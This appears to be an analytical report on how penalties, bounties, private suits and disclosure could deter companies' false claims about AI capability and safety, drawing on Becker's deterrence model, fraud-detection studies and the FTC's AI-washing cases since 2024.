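# Deterring False Claims About AI Capability and Safety When Enforcement Is Rare

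## When a false AI claim pays

A false AI claim is a materially untrue or unsupported statement about what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do, how far a company uses AI, or how safe a system is. The press calls the practice "AI washing", after "greenwashing", the term for exaggerated environmental claims. The motive is mostly money. Phrases such as "AI-powered" can raise a company's valuation and bring in customers, according to Debevoise's *AI Washing* (2026), a law firm's overview. US law already forbids most such claims, but agencies and courts punish few of them. When punishment is unlikely, a false claim can be worth making even if the penalty looks heavy.

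Four instruments might change that: penalties multiplied to make up for violations that go unpunished, bounties for whistleblowers, private rights to sue, and mandatory disclosure. To compare them, it helps to know what legally counts as a false claim and what a company could gain or lose by making one.

DoNotPay, a US company, sold subscriptions to a chatbot that it advertised as "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, charged that the company had not tested whether the chatbot worked at the level of a human lawyer and had not hired attorneys to check its legal output. The final order requires DoNotPay to pay $193,000, according to the FTC. DoNotPay overstated what its AI could do, but a cruder kind of false claim is to say that a company uses AI when it does not. Debevoise describes a founder whom the Securities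 and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, charged with raising money by claiming that the company used AI when human contract workers were doing the job.

A company can overstate a product's safety record or the precautions it takes. Elsayed (2026), in *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy*, describes a hypothetical company that publishes an AI ethics pledge but has no policy, board or audits to carry it out. Such a pledge may be too vague to count as a false claim, but it becomes one if it asserts a fact, such as that outside auditors test every model before release.

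### How US law reaches such claims

The main rule protecting buyers is the ban on deceptive practices in Section 5 of the FTC Act. Under the FTC's (1983) policy statement on deception, a representation or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and if it is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and it generally presumes the same of claims about safety. It does not have to show that anyone was deceived, and no element of the test concerns the seller's state of mind.

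A companion rule requires substantiation, the evidence an advertiser must hold for a factual claim when making it. The FTC (1984) requires a "reasonable basis" before the advertisement runs. How much evidence that takes depends on the type of claim and product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of testing it, and what experts in the field think reasonable. A company that advertises that "tests prove" something must have those tests. The rule makes the agency's job easier because it can win by showing that the company lacked adequate evidence, without proving that the claim was false. Even a true claim breaks the rule if the company had nothing to support it at the time, although the FTC often declines to bring a case when later evidence supports the claim. The complaint against DoNotPay relied on this kind of missing evidence.

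Investors rely on securities law. Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general anti-fraud rule, covers material misstatements made in connection with buying or selling securities, including in private financing rounds. The plaintiff must prove scienter, meaning that the speaker intended to deceive or was reckless about the truth. Section 11 of the Securities Act covers misstatements in the registration document for a public offering, and it doesn't require investors to prove scienter against the company that issued the shares. So the same sentence about an AI product can be harder to punish in a call with investors than on a sales page.

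Neither body of law covers puffery, which is praise too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. Debevoise puts calling basic automation "intelligent" at the more defensible end of the range. But in a case the FTC cites, a company argued that calling its television antenna an "electronic miracle" was puffery. It lost because, amid other grossly exaggerated claims, the phrase would lead buyers to believe the antenna really was better than its rivals. A claim that gives a percentage is more specific, and so much harder to defend as puffery.

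A chatbot's wrong answer differs from a company's false statement about the chatbot. In July, the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement under which AI companies could be deceiving consumers if they steer outputs toward undisclosed ideological objectives. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that under the proposal, "hallucinations", inaccurate outputs that stem from the limits of the technology, generally do not raise the same concern. A vendor has not lied just because its model makes mistakes, but it has a substantiation problem if it advertises an error rate it has never measured.

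### Becker's model

The standard account of when breaking a rule pays comes from the economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*. The essay, which appeared again in a collection as Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), drops special theories of the criminal character and treats an offence like any other economic choice. People offend if they expect to do better that way than by putting their time and resources to other use. Becker writes the expected utility of an offence as

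EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where Y is the income from the offence, f is the punishment converted into money, p is the probability of conviction, and U turns money into satisfaction. With probability p the offender keeps Y minus the punishment, and otherwise keeps all of Y. For a firm that is neutral about risk, valuing a dollar at a dollar whatever the odds, this reduces to Y − pf. Now let g be what the false claim brings in beyond what an honest one would have earned, and write F for the penalty. The firm gains from lying when

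g > pF + R

The product pF is the expected penalty. This version adds R, the expected loss of reputation, which is the future business the firm would lose if customers found out, multiplied by the chance that they do. R is separate from pF because customers can leave without waiting for a court.

In some markets R provides most of the deterrence. The FTC looks closely before bringing a deception case over a product that is cheap, frequently bought and easy to judge, because it reasons that sellers who want repeat customers have little incentive to misrepresent such a product. Business software built on AI often has none of these features. It can be expensive, buyers may commit to it for years, and Elsayed notes that outsiders find technical claims about it hard to verify.

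Becker was mainly interested in what the state should do. In his model, society's loss from offences is the net damage they cause, plus the cost of catching and convicting offenders, plus the social cost of the punishments. Fines cost society almost nothing, because somebody else receives what the offender loses, whereas prisons use up guards, buildings and the prisoner's time. If offenders are risk-neutral and respond only to the product pF, the state can halve p, double F, and get the same number of offences for less money. The logical extreme is a p close to zero and an enormous fine for the few offenders who are caught.

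Becker acknowledged that the argument has a limit, because fines alone are not enough when the harm exceeds what the offender owns. Lawyers call such an offender judgment-proof, and a young AI company that makes large claims but has few assets can easily be one. Becker proposed adding prison or other punishments in these cases.

One fair objection is that executives do not multiply probabilities. Becker's reply was that the theory assumes neither perfect knowledge nor lightning-fast calculation, only that people offend less as the expected penalty rises. That seems right as far as it goes, but it means that the p that matters is the company's own estimate, which a sanction nobody hears about will not change. A harder problem is that some false AI claims involve no decision to lie. Debevoise notes that marketing teams often write about AI without fully understanding how the company's technology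 works. For them, the expected penalty affects whether to pay for a technical check before publishing. The gain from skipping the check may be small, so a modest pF could be enough to change that decision, but it would not deter a founder whose next funding round depends on the claim.

### The three parts of p

Becker defined p as the share of all offences that end in conviction. For a false AI claim, it is useful to split this sanction probability into the steps that a case has to pass:

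p = detection × pursuit × liability

Detection is the chance that someone outside the company's control learns that the claim is false or unsupported. Pursuit is the chance that, if that happens, an agency or a plaintiff brings a case. Liability is the chance that, if a case is brought, it ends in a sanction, by judgment or settlement.

Cases drop out at every step, for different reasons. To detect false claims, the FTC once demanded evidence from many firms in an industry at once. It ended these "rounds" in 1984 after concluding that they were costly and yielded little more than case-by-case work, and turned to nonpublic requests to individual companies. A company that has attracted no attention is therefore unlikely to have to show its evidence. Pursuit depends on budgets and priorities, and Debevoise wrote in May 2026 that federal regulators had become less active under the current administration.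 A case that is pursued can still fail because the words were puffery, the plaintiff cannot prove scienter, or the parties disagree over what the claim meant.

Suppose, for illustration, that detection is 25%, pursuit 40% and liability 50%. Their product, p, is 5%, although none of the three is very low on its own. Because p cannot exceed the smallest of the three, it cannot rise above 25% if outsiders detect only a quarter of false claims, even if prosecutors bring and win every case they hear of.

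### A vendor that claims 90%

Suppose a vendor advertises that its AI customer service system resolves 90% of queries unaided, when the true figure is 50%. A buyer who planned for staff to handle ten queries in every hundred now needs them to handle fifty. The claim brings the vendor an extra $5 million and costs buyers $8 million, partly from overpaying and partly from bringing back staff. The sanction probability is 5%, and the vendor's assets, including the proceeds of the claim, total $20 million. The example excludes reputation, so R is zero.

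The claim is express and numerical, so it is material and not puffery, and the vendor needed a reasonable basis for it before publishing. If the vendor also told investors 90% when its own logs showed 50%, those logs would also be evidence of scienter.

The false claim is still profitable. To remove the gain, the expected penalty must reach $5 million, which at a p of 5% requires a fine of $100 million. This target follows the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's rule, which Becker quotes, that punishment should outweigh the advantage of the offence. A more demanding target is based on the harm. In Becker's model, the right fine equals the harm done when conviction is certain and costs nothing. At a p of 5%, the equivalent fine is $8 million divided by 0.05, or $160 million. This higher fine leaves a margin in case a court underestimates the vendor's profit, but it also gives honest vendors more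 to fear from a mistaken verdict. If they respond by withholding true and useful claims, the result is over-deterrence.

The vendor cannot pay either sum. The most it can lose is $20 million, so whether the fine is $100 million, $160 million or $1 billion, its expected penalty is at most $1 million and the lie is still worth at least $4 million on average. Deterring the vendor requires raising p to at least 25% ($5 million divided by $20 million), the point at which a fine it can pay cancels the gain.

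| Sanction probability | Fine that removes the $5 million gain | Fine that matches the $8 million harm | Can the vendor pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $100 million | $160 million | Neither |
| 10% | $50 million | $80 million | Neither |
| 25% | $20 million | $32 million | Only the first |
| 40% | $12.5 million | $20 million | Both |

Disgorgement, an order to give up the profit from a violation, is an even weaker deterrent on its own. If a vendor has a 5% chance of having to give up $5 million in profit, its expected loss is $250,000. Disgorgement alone cancels the expected gain only when p is 100%.

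Actual payments can be far smaller than the vendor's $20 million. At a p of 5%, DoNotPay's $193,000 payment amounts to an expected penalty of $9,650. Under orders that the FTC (2026) finalized in August, Cox Media Group and two other firms must pay a combined $930,000 to settle allegations that they deceived customers about an AI-powered marketing service called "Active Listening". At the same p, their combined expected penalty is $46,500. These figures exclude legal fees and the burden of complying with an order, but expected penalties this small would deter only a company that expected to gain very little from a false claim.

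### Which term each instrument changes

Multiplying penalties raises F. The ideal multiplier is 1/p, which is 20 for the vendor and turns $8 million of harm into the $160 million fine. The main appeal of a multiplier is that it needs no extra investigators. It can work on a company rich enough to pay, but raising the vendor's fine past $20 million has no effect.

Bounties raise p, mainly by making detection more likely. A bounty is a share of the money recovered, paid to the person whose information led to the recovery. An engineer at the vendor who has seen the logs knows that the true rate is 50%, and could also help establish liability by handing over documents that prove what management knew.

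Private suits mostly make pursuit more likely, because a private right of action lets injured people or competitors sue without waiting for a public agency. Buyers can bring class actions under state consumer law. Competitors can sue under the Lanham Act, the federal statute on false advertising between businesses. Debevoise notes that a successful plaintiff under the Act can seek an injunction, the defendant's profits and attorney fees. A rival that builds similar systems may also suspect sooner than a regulator that the 90% claim is false. Any damages still come out of the same $20 million, so private suits help against this vendor by making a sanction more likely, not larger.

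Disclosure makes false claims easier to detect and prove. In the example, a buyer who sees half of all queries reach its staff may suspect the claim is false, but the vendor can blame the buyer's setup or count every query that a frustrated customer abandons as "resolved". If the vendor had to publish its resolution rate and how it counts, buyers could compare results and a court could hold the vendor to a fixed definition. Disclosure can also raise R, since customers who can check a claim can leave without suing.

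With the illustrative figures for the three parts of p, improving only one part would not be enough for a $20 million fine to deter the lie. Perfect detection would raise p only to 20%, certain pursuit to 12.5% and certain liability to 10%. Smaller improvements to all three can raise p further. If bounties raised detection from 25% to 60%, private suits raised pursuit from 40% to 70%, and disclosure raised liability from 50% to 60%, p would be 25.2%, and the expected fine would slightly exceed the vendor's gain from the lie.

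## How much false claiming goes undetected

The vendor example assumed that outsiders detect a quarter of false claims. Enforcement records alone cannot confirm or refute that figure, because they list only offenders who were caught. Estimating the detection rate requires an event that exposed offences that would otherwise have stayed hidden. No such event has happened yet for AI claims, but one happened for corporate accounting in 2001, when the auditing firm Arthur Andersen collapsed.

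### The collapse of Arthur Andersen

Andersen audited about a fifth of large US public companies. One of them was Enron, an energy company whose accounting scandal broke in late 2001 and led to Andersen's collapse. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for anything Andersen had missed. Journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) searched the same companies for similar scandals. Companies with other auditors attracted less suspicion.

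Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, treated this as a natural experiment, a study that uses an outside event to separate cause from correlation. They compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. In each group they counted the frauds that had started before December 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Nobody saw Andersen's fall coming, so it cannot have discouraged frauds that had already started. A difference between the groups should therefore reflect how hard people looked.

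In either group, the share of companies caught equals the share committing fraud multiplied by the chance of detection:

caught among former Andersen clients = P(fraud) × D_A

caught among other companies = P(fraud) × D

D is the detection rate under normal scrutiny, and D_A is the rate under the intense scrutiny that followed Andersen's collapse. Both lines use the same P(fraud), which assumes that Andersen's clients were as likely to commit fraud as other companies. Dividing the second line by the first cancels P(fraud) and leaves D / D_A. If the intense scrutiny exposed every fraud, D_A is 1 and the ratio equals D. In that case, if 3% of former Andersen clients and 1% of other companies were found to have committed fraud, normal scrutiny would catch one fraud in three.

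Dyck and colleagues ran this calculation on four kinds of misconduct.

| What counted as a caught case | Cases | Estimated share normally caught |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that an auditor exposed | 21 | 29% |
| Restatement of past accounts, other than for clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
| Securities class action | 63 | 47% |
| SEC accounting enforcement release | 59 | 52% |

Their best estimate is 33%, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. It pools the first two rows because a new auditor is well placed to find the problems in them.

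In an average year between 1998 and 2005, about 3.4% of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later came to light. If those were a third of all the companies committing fraud, the true share was about 10%. The same calculation raises the share of companies with accounting misstatements from 13.5% to 41%, though many of those misstatements were minor. Even the 10% figure is for alleged fraud, since the companies settled and no court ruled on intent.

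To calculate the cost of fraud, Dyck and colleagues used two earlier estimates, that a detected fraud costs shareholders 25% of the company's equity value and that an undetected one costs about 11%. The average, weighted by the detection rate, is roughly 16%. With 10% of companies committing fraud, the annual loss is 1.6% of the value of all US public companies, or $830 billion at 2021 prices. That dollar figure is their least reliable result because it applies fraud rates from around 2000 to a stock market almost two decades later.

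The 33% covers only detection, the first of the three parts of p. A class action or an SEC release also requires somebody to pursue the case. But if plaintiffs and the SEC were equally likely to pursue and win a case in both groups, those chances cancel out of the ratio, just as P(fraud) does, leaving only the chance of detection.

### Did the new auditors find nearly everything?

The assumption that D_A equals 1 is implausible if taken literally. Auditors read accounts, and some frauds leave little trace in them. For example, one class action in the data concerned the auction house Sotheby's, whose shareholders complained that it had not told them how much of its revenue came from fixing prices with its rival Christie's. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied all reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 and found that detection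 ordinarily depended on employees, the media and industry regulators more than on investors, auditors or the SEC. Some clients also kept the same audit partner after changing firms. By one estimate that the Andersen study cites, the partner in charge moved to another firm and took the client along in about a quarter of cases.

If the intense scrutiny missed some frauds, the normal detection rate is below 33%. It would be 25% if the scrutiny exposed three quarters of frauds, and about 17% if it exposed half. Enron probably also made auditors more careful with companies that had never used Andersen, which would also inflate the estimate. For these reasons, Dyck and colleagues call their estimate an upper bound.

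The estimate would also be too low if Andersen's clients were more fraudulent from the start. Dyck and colleagues found no statistically significant sign of this on eight measures covering 1998 to 2000, although 16.4% of Andersen's clients had misstatements that led to restatements, against 13.7% of other companies. If that gap was real, the restatement estimate should be about 40% instead of 34%. The researchers also repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the special attention had faded, and the two groups no longer differed significantly. This is fairly good evidence that Andersen's clients were not more fraudulent to begin with.

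The second error could come from the new auditors' incentives. An auditor taking over a disgraced rival's client might restate anything doubtful while it can still blame the previous auditor. Some of those restatements would correct judgment calls, not hidden misconduct. The estimate from securities fraud exposed by auditors is less open to this doubt and is similar, at 29%, but it rests on only 21 cases and could easily be far off.

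Estimates of the detection rate vary by method and between versions of the same study. A 2014 draft of *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, estimated that one quarter of fraud was detected and that one large company in seven was committing it. A 2018 model by the accounting researcher Zakolyukina, cited in the published study, put the detection rate at only 6%. That model covers a much wider range of accounting manipulation and estimates that 73% of chief executives engage in it, so many of the undetected cases may be small.

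The estimate from class actions falls from 47% to 29% among public companies with assets below $750 million, probably because lawyers have less to gain from suing a small company. Many AI vendors are smaller still and have no public shareholders to sue them.

### What companies say and whom they hire

Researchers have begun to look for false AI claims more directly, by comparing what a company says about AI with the people it employs. *AI Washing* (Li, 2025) does this using employee resumes and earnings calls, the quarterly calls on which managers present results to investors. Li's 2026 update covers 721 US public companies and 20,135 company-quarters between 2016 and mid-2024. It leaves out technology companies, companies with fewer than 100 employee profiles, and companies that never discussed AI.

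To measure "AI talk", Li built a new list of AI terms for each year, since managers who spoke of "big data" in 2016 were speaking of "generative AI" by 2023. A language model read the passages containing those terms. In the updated version, the measure keeps only statements about plans to develop AI in-house. The measure of "AI walk" uses job descriptions on resumes to count the roles that contribute to in-house AI development. Li checked both measures against later AI patents and found that AI walk predicted the number and quality of patents, while AI talk did not.

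Companies that talk more about AI employ more AI staff, but mainly because large, well-funded companies do both. Following individual companies over time is more telling, and on average a company does not hire more AI staff after talking about AI more than usual. In the 2025 draft, talk did predict hiring before 2019, but the link weakened considerably afterwards. Li also counts 246 "incidents" between 2016 and mid-2022 in which a company announced plans and then hired nobody for AI work in the next two years. Smaller companies and manufacturers were more prone to this.

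A one-standard-deviation increase in talk (a typical-sized difference) went with a 0.2% higher share price over the three days around the call, or $20 million for a company worth $10 billion. Within a year, that gain had reversed to a loss of 1.9%. An equivalent increase in hiring had no immediate effect but went with a 9.3% gain after twelve months. The short-run result for talk looks more reliable than the reversal, because in the 2025 draft, talk in general still went with somewhat higher returns a year later, and only talk without hiring went with lower ones.

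A company that gains 0.2% and later loses 1.9% is worse off for it, unless the people who decide what to say benefit before the loss arrives. Li found two signs of this. Companies talked much more about AI on calls held within a week of an upcoming share sale, without hiring more, and the share price gain from such talk was then about seven times as large as usual. Li also compared companies by how much the chief executive's wealth changes when the share price moves by 1%. After the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, the companies where this change was largest increased their AI talk sharply, and their hiring did not keep pace. Pay was not assigned at random, so these executives may also have run the companies with the most reason to discuss ChatGPT. But companies with high and low values on this measure had followed similar trends before the launch, which makes the incentive explanation more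 plausible.

In terms of Becker's model, the reversal is part of R, the reputational loss. The reversal hurts whoever owns the shares a year later, so it does little to deter an executive who has already sold or a company that has already raised money.

### The same pattern in China

Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, applied a similar test to about 2,300 companies listed in mainland China, using 45,128 company-quarters from 2018 to mid-2025. They measured talk by the density of AI terms in company documents, and raised the score when an AI model that reads images and text judged that a presentation's charts did not support its words. They measured action by combining patents, spending on software and data assets, and the share of pay going to technical staff.

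They too found that a company's talk did not predict its later investment. Among companies that had trouble raising money, more talk was associated with less investment. A one-standard-deviation increase in the talk score was associated with a rise in the share price of about 1.3% in the days around an earnings announcement. The companies they flag for "AI washing" then did badly over the following 180 days. Part of this poor performance may be built into the method, because they flag a company partly for investing little over the next four quarters. A company that runs into trouble will cut investment and lose value at the same time, whether or not its earlier claims were false.

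Wen and Guo flag 12.4% of company-quarters, but this figure doesn't measure the share of companies making false claims. They flag a company if it ranks in the top 30% of its industry for talk about AI and in the bottom half for later investment. If talk and investment were unrelated, those cut-offs would flag about 15% of observations (0.30 × 0.50), so the 12.4% depends mostly on where the cut-offs were set. It is more revealing that the flagged companies had also talked more than their peers about blockchain and the metaverse during those earlier booms, with no sign that they built the corresponding businesses.

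### Competition can also keep companies quiet

Companies can understate their AI work as well as exaggerate it. Describing the work in detail may help rivals copy it, so tougher competition could lead companies to understate what they do. *Caught up in the AI rat race* (Ju, 2025) calls this "hushing" and tests whether companies respond to competition more often by hushing or by washing. The sample contains 26,333 annual observations of 3,862 US companies from 2011 to 2023.

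Ju sorted companies into tenths among their peers, first by how much each company's annual report said about AI investments it had already made, and then by the share of its employees with AI skills. The gap is the first rank minus the second, so it is positive when a company says more about AI than its workforce warrants. Ju measured competitive pressure as the research spending of a company's rivals relative to its own.

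More pressure led to more overstatement on average. A one-standard-deviation increase in pressure widened the gap by 0.78 of a rank, about 15% of its standard deviation. Companies under pressure did invest more in AI, but their disclosures grew faster than their investment. The result held when Ju checked that competition was the cause, using tax credits that encouraged rivals in other states to spend more on research. In a later abstract of *Caught up in the AI rat race*, the effect disappears among companies with the most to lose from revealing their plans. Companies with valuable secrets therefore still have a reason to say nothing, and over-deterrence would give them another.

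In *Does technological peer pressure distort the informativeness of corporate AI investment disclosure?*, Ju (2026) also found that overstating companies in this sample attracted more capital but performed no better than companies whose disclosures matched their investment. But rankings among peers cannot measure how common overstatement is, because the ranks would stay the same if every company in an industry doubled its claims.

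### Why a gap is not proof of an unlawful statement

Suppose a retailer tells investors it plans to build its own AI system for forecasting demand. Six months later it finds a cheaper system, buys it, and hires no AI staff. Li's method could count this as an incident, although the statement was true when the retailer made it. The SEC would need to show a material misstatement and scienter, and a change of plan shows neither. Much of what managers say about AI on earnings calls is also vague enough to be puffery.

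Resumes are an imperfect record of what a company does. Employees write them, and some exaggerate or never post one. Outside contractors may not appear on the payroll. Ju argues that inflated resumes would make companies look more invested in AI than they are and so hide overstatement. That is probably right on average, but it does not help determine whether a particular company lied.

The method also misses many claims that would be unlawful. A company can employ hundreds of AI engineers and still invent an accuracy figure or a safety test. The studies by Li and by Wen and Guo both exclude technology companies, which sell much of the AI that customers buy. Private vendors such as DoNotPay hold no earnings calls to analyze.

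Ju sorted the companies that overstated their AI investment into five groups by the size of the overstatement. The group with the largest overstatements faced a disproportionate share of the lawsuits over AI claims. That makes a large overstatement a sensible reason to investigate. The pattern may also mean that plaintiffs' lawyers, like researchers, start with the companies that talk the most about AI.

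### A false label that users did not notice

Customers use the product, which might make them better placed than investors to catch a false claim. Von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, tested this with a computer mouse. They asked 28 students to click on targets of various sizes and distances in three rounds. The researchers described the mouse as ordinary in one round, said machine learning was smoothing its movements in another, and said in a third that it was adapting to signals from a sensor under the participant's hand. The mouse was the same unmodified one throughout, and the sensor measured nothing.

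Before each round, the students rated from 1 to 7 how well they expected to do with that version compared with the others. They gave the ordinary mouse an average of 3.6 and each of the supposed AI versions about 5.6. Their performance barely changed. The error rate was 9.0% with the ordinary mouse, 8.2% with the "predictive" one and 9.0% with the one that supposedly read body signals, and the differences were not statistically significant. Ratings of workload and usability did not reliably differ either.

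Yet in interviews most of the students said they had noticed some AI support. Several described the "predictive" mouse as smoother or faster. Some wondered whether practice explained the improvement, but nobody suspected deception, even when the researchers asked about it directly. Almost all the students were studying technical subjects, so a lack of technical background probably doesn't explain why they didn't suspect it.

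The experiment was small and short. It used staged error messages and a fake connection to an AI service, a more elaborate deception than most advertising. Nobody had paid for the mouse or depended on it. A business that bought software to handle 90% of its queries would have records to check and a strong reason to check them. But when a false label doesn't change how well the product works, users have little to complain about, so a regulator that waits for complaints will rarely hear about such claims.

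### A range for p

No study has yet estimated p for false AI claims. Calculating it requires the number of sanctions and the number of false claims. Sanctions can be counted because agencies and courts publish their cases. The number of false claims is unknown because the studies of talk and hiring measure gaps between the two, and nobody has checked a representative sample of AI claims to see how many were false. The Andersen study estimates detection, but for accounting fraud two decades ago.

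Detection rates for accounting fraud can still give a rough range for false AI claims, if those are no easier to detect. The range runs from 6% (Zakolyukina) to 33% (Dyck and colleagues). The assumption seems reasonable for most AI claims, because public companies must hire auditors to examine their accounts every year, and no comparable routine exists for checking what companies say about AI. The range may be too low for claims that any customer can test.

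Estimating how often detected false claims are pursued and lead to liability requires a separate assumption. For large companies between 1998 and 2005, Dyck and colleagues' data contain 676 restatements, 241 securities class actions and 122 SEC accounting releases. Treating restatements as the detected cases, and every class action or SEC release as a sanction, gives a rate of 36% for private suits and 18% for the SEC. These ratios are crude because the categories overlap only in part. Many restatements also corrected honest mistakes, so the rate for real fraud was probably higher. The rate for false AI claims could be lower, however, because a restatement is a public admission that the accounts were wrong, and those who make false AI claims seldom make a comparable admission.

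Combining the low figures gives a p of about 1%, and the high figures give about 12%. The table applies both values to the vendor from the earlier example, which gains $5 million from its false claim and has $20 million in assets. The last row assumes that every detected case ends in a sanction.

| Case | Detection | Detected cases that end in a sanction | p | Fine that removes the $5 million gain |
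|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6% | 18% | 1.1% | $463 million |
| High | 33% | 36% | 12% | $42 million |
| Every detected case punished | 33% | 100% | 33% | $15 million |

The range of 1% to 12% is wide, but it includes the 5% used earlier. Claims about product performance that buyers can measure probably belong near the top, while claims about internal matters, such as how a company tests its models for safety, probably belong near the bottom because only insiders can check them. Across the whole range, the fine needed to deter the vendor is more than twice what it owns. The vendor could pay a sufficient fine only in the last row, where every detected case is punished.

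## The Federal Trade Commission's AI cases since 2024

In September 2024, the FTC announced five AI cases under the name Operation AI Comply. One was the case against DoNotPay. Three others targeted schemes that sold people online stores and promised that AI would help make the stores profitable. According to the FTC, buyers lost at least $25 million to one of these schemes, Ascend Ecom, and more than $15.9 million to another, FBA Machine. The fifth case was against Rytr, whose AI writing assistant could produce detailed customer reviews from very little input.

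### Thirteen cases, or more

The FTC filed thirteen "AI-washing" cases between 2024 and May 2026, according to a law firm's alert, DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026). That total matches the original five cases plus eight later ones: Evolv and IntelliVision in late 2024; accessiBe, Click Profit, Workado, Growth Cave and Air AI in 2025; and Cox Media Group (CMG) in May 2026.

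Higher counts mostly come from a wider definition. CMG's case involved three companies and three complaints, so counting complaints gives fifteen. The FTC listed five earlier cases as forerunners of Operation AI Comply, including one against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for using facial recognition without reasonable safeguards, which is not a false claim about AI. A search for "AI" would also turn up the case against the cash advance app Cleo AI. The FTC is returning more than $15.8 million to Cleo AI's customers, but *FTC Returns More Than $15.8 Million to Consumers* (2026) describes deception about the size and timing of cash advances, not about AI.

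Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, counts more than a dozen cases in 2025 alone. That seems inconsistent with the filings, since only five of the thirteen cases date from 2025. The thirteen also include the case against Rytr, which a strict definition of a false AI claim would exclude because the FTC did not accuse the company of overstating what its product could do.

The FTC brought eight of the thirteen cases between June 2024 and January 2025, and only five in the sixteen months after that. This suggests that scrutiny has not intensified, although Fleischaker writes that it has. Troutman's *False Advertising Liability, FTC Scrutiny, and Competitive Litigation* (2026) still counted thirteen cases in late August. The federal actions that the *Wiley Consumer Protection Download* (2026) selected for early October concerned matters such as car prices, martial arts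 franchises and contact lenses.

In the summer of 2026, the FTC opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which summarizes reports by CBS and ABC. In October it demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, according to Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). The investigation would become a false-claim case only if the FTC charged a company with misrepresenting its products or precautions.

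Thirteen cases in two years is about six or seven a year. At that rate, the FTC alone would produce a sanction probability of 5% only if about 130 companies a year made false AI claims. So many businesses now advertise AI that the true number is probably much higher, which would make the FTC's contribution to p correspondingly lower.

### What the companies paid

The FTC's announcements describe the claim, the evidence and the payment in each of these seven cases. All seven settled, so the evidence consists of allegations that no court has tested.

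| Company | Claim | Evidence against it | Money paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | Its "robot lawyer" could substitute for a human one | No tests against a human lawyer's work, and no attorneys hired to check it | $193,000 |
| Evolv | Its scanners detect all weapons and ignore harmless items | Missed a seven-inch knife later used in a school stabbing; flagged laptops and water bottles | None |
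| IntelliVision | Its facial recognition has no gender or racial bias and learned from millions of faces | No adequate support for the bias claim; images of about 100,000 people | None |
| accessiBe | Its software can make any website meet accessibility guidelines | Did not do so for all customers' websites | $1 million |
| Workado | Its detector is 98% accurate at telling AI text from human text | 53% accurate on general text in independent tests | None |
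| Air AI | Buyers would earn back tens of thousands of dollars within days or months | Buyers often did not recover what they had paid | $50,000 |
| CMG and two partners | "Active Listening" targets ads using conversations that smart devices overhear, with consent | No voice data and no consent; the firms resold email lists | $930,000 |

The seven payments total about $2.2 million, and the median is $50,000. Three of the companies paid nothing. Workado's case looks especially strong because the company claimed a specific number and a test contradicted it. A detector that is right 53% of the time is almost useless, since guessing between two equally common answers would be right 50% of the time. The FTC also alleged that Workado's model had learned to classify only academic writing, although the company advertised training on blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The order against Workado nevertheless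 lists no payment.

The FTC's settlement with Evolv imposed no fine but required the company to let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. Schools made up half of Evolv's business, so many cancellations could have hurt it more than a fine. But NYU's *Schools stick with Evolv after FTC action* describes strong customer loyalty afterwards. PYMNTS's *FTC: Evolv Oversold Abilities of AI-Powered Weapon Detector* reported that Evolv told the public the FTC had not challenged the "fundamental effectiveness" of its technology. Customers may have been satisfied with the scanners, or may have found it expensive to switch. Either way, the damage to Evolv's reputation did little to make up for the lack of a fine.

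### Years between the first doubts and a complaint

In several of these cases, outsiders had raised the problem long before the FTC acted. Roselli, who wrote *FTC Catches up to #accessiBe* (2025), had been tracking the company's claims since 2020, about five years before the FTC's complaint. Evolv's scanner missed the knife in October 2022, and the FTC announced its case in November 2024. The blogger Willison (2026) had written about CMG's pitch in September 2024, some twenty months before the FTC's announcement. He theorized then that the marketing team had invented a fancy name for ordinary ad targeting without understanding the technology.

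Better detection alone would probably not have stopped these claims much sooner. A company also keeps profiting from a false claim until the FTC issues an order. If the claim adds $100,000 a month in profit and the case takes two years, the company makes $2.4 million, more than all seven settlements combined.

### Why a first offence is cheap

Until 2021, the FTC could usually seek an injunction and refunds in a single federal lawsuit under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act. The section allows permanent injunctions, and courts had for decades let the FTC use it to seek repayment as well. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Section 13(b) lets the FTC stop unlawful conduct but does not let it recover money for past conduct. The case concerned a payday lending business that had misled borrowers about the cost of their loans. A lower court had ordered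 the business to pay about $1.27 billion.

The FTC can still seek money when a complaint alleges only violations of the FTC Act, as the one against CMG did, but the process is longer. DLA Piper explains that the agency must first win a final cease-and-desist order in an administrative proceeding, then file a second case in federal court to ask for money. In that second case, the statute also requires the agency to show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

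This extra requirement removes much of the advantage of the substantiation rule. The FTC can get an order by showing that a company didn't test its claim, but to get money it needs evidence of something closer to fraud. A company whose marketing team repeated an engineer's guess might pay nothing.

The weakness also affects settlements, because a company deciding whether to settle compares the offer with what the FTC could win after two proceedings, discounted for the chance that the FTC loses one of them. CMG still agreed to pay $930,000, perhaps because the allegation was so damaging. The FTC alleged that the service used no voice data and resold email lists at a significant markup.

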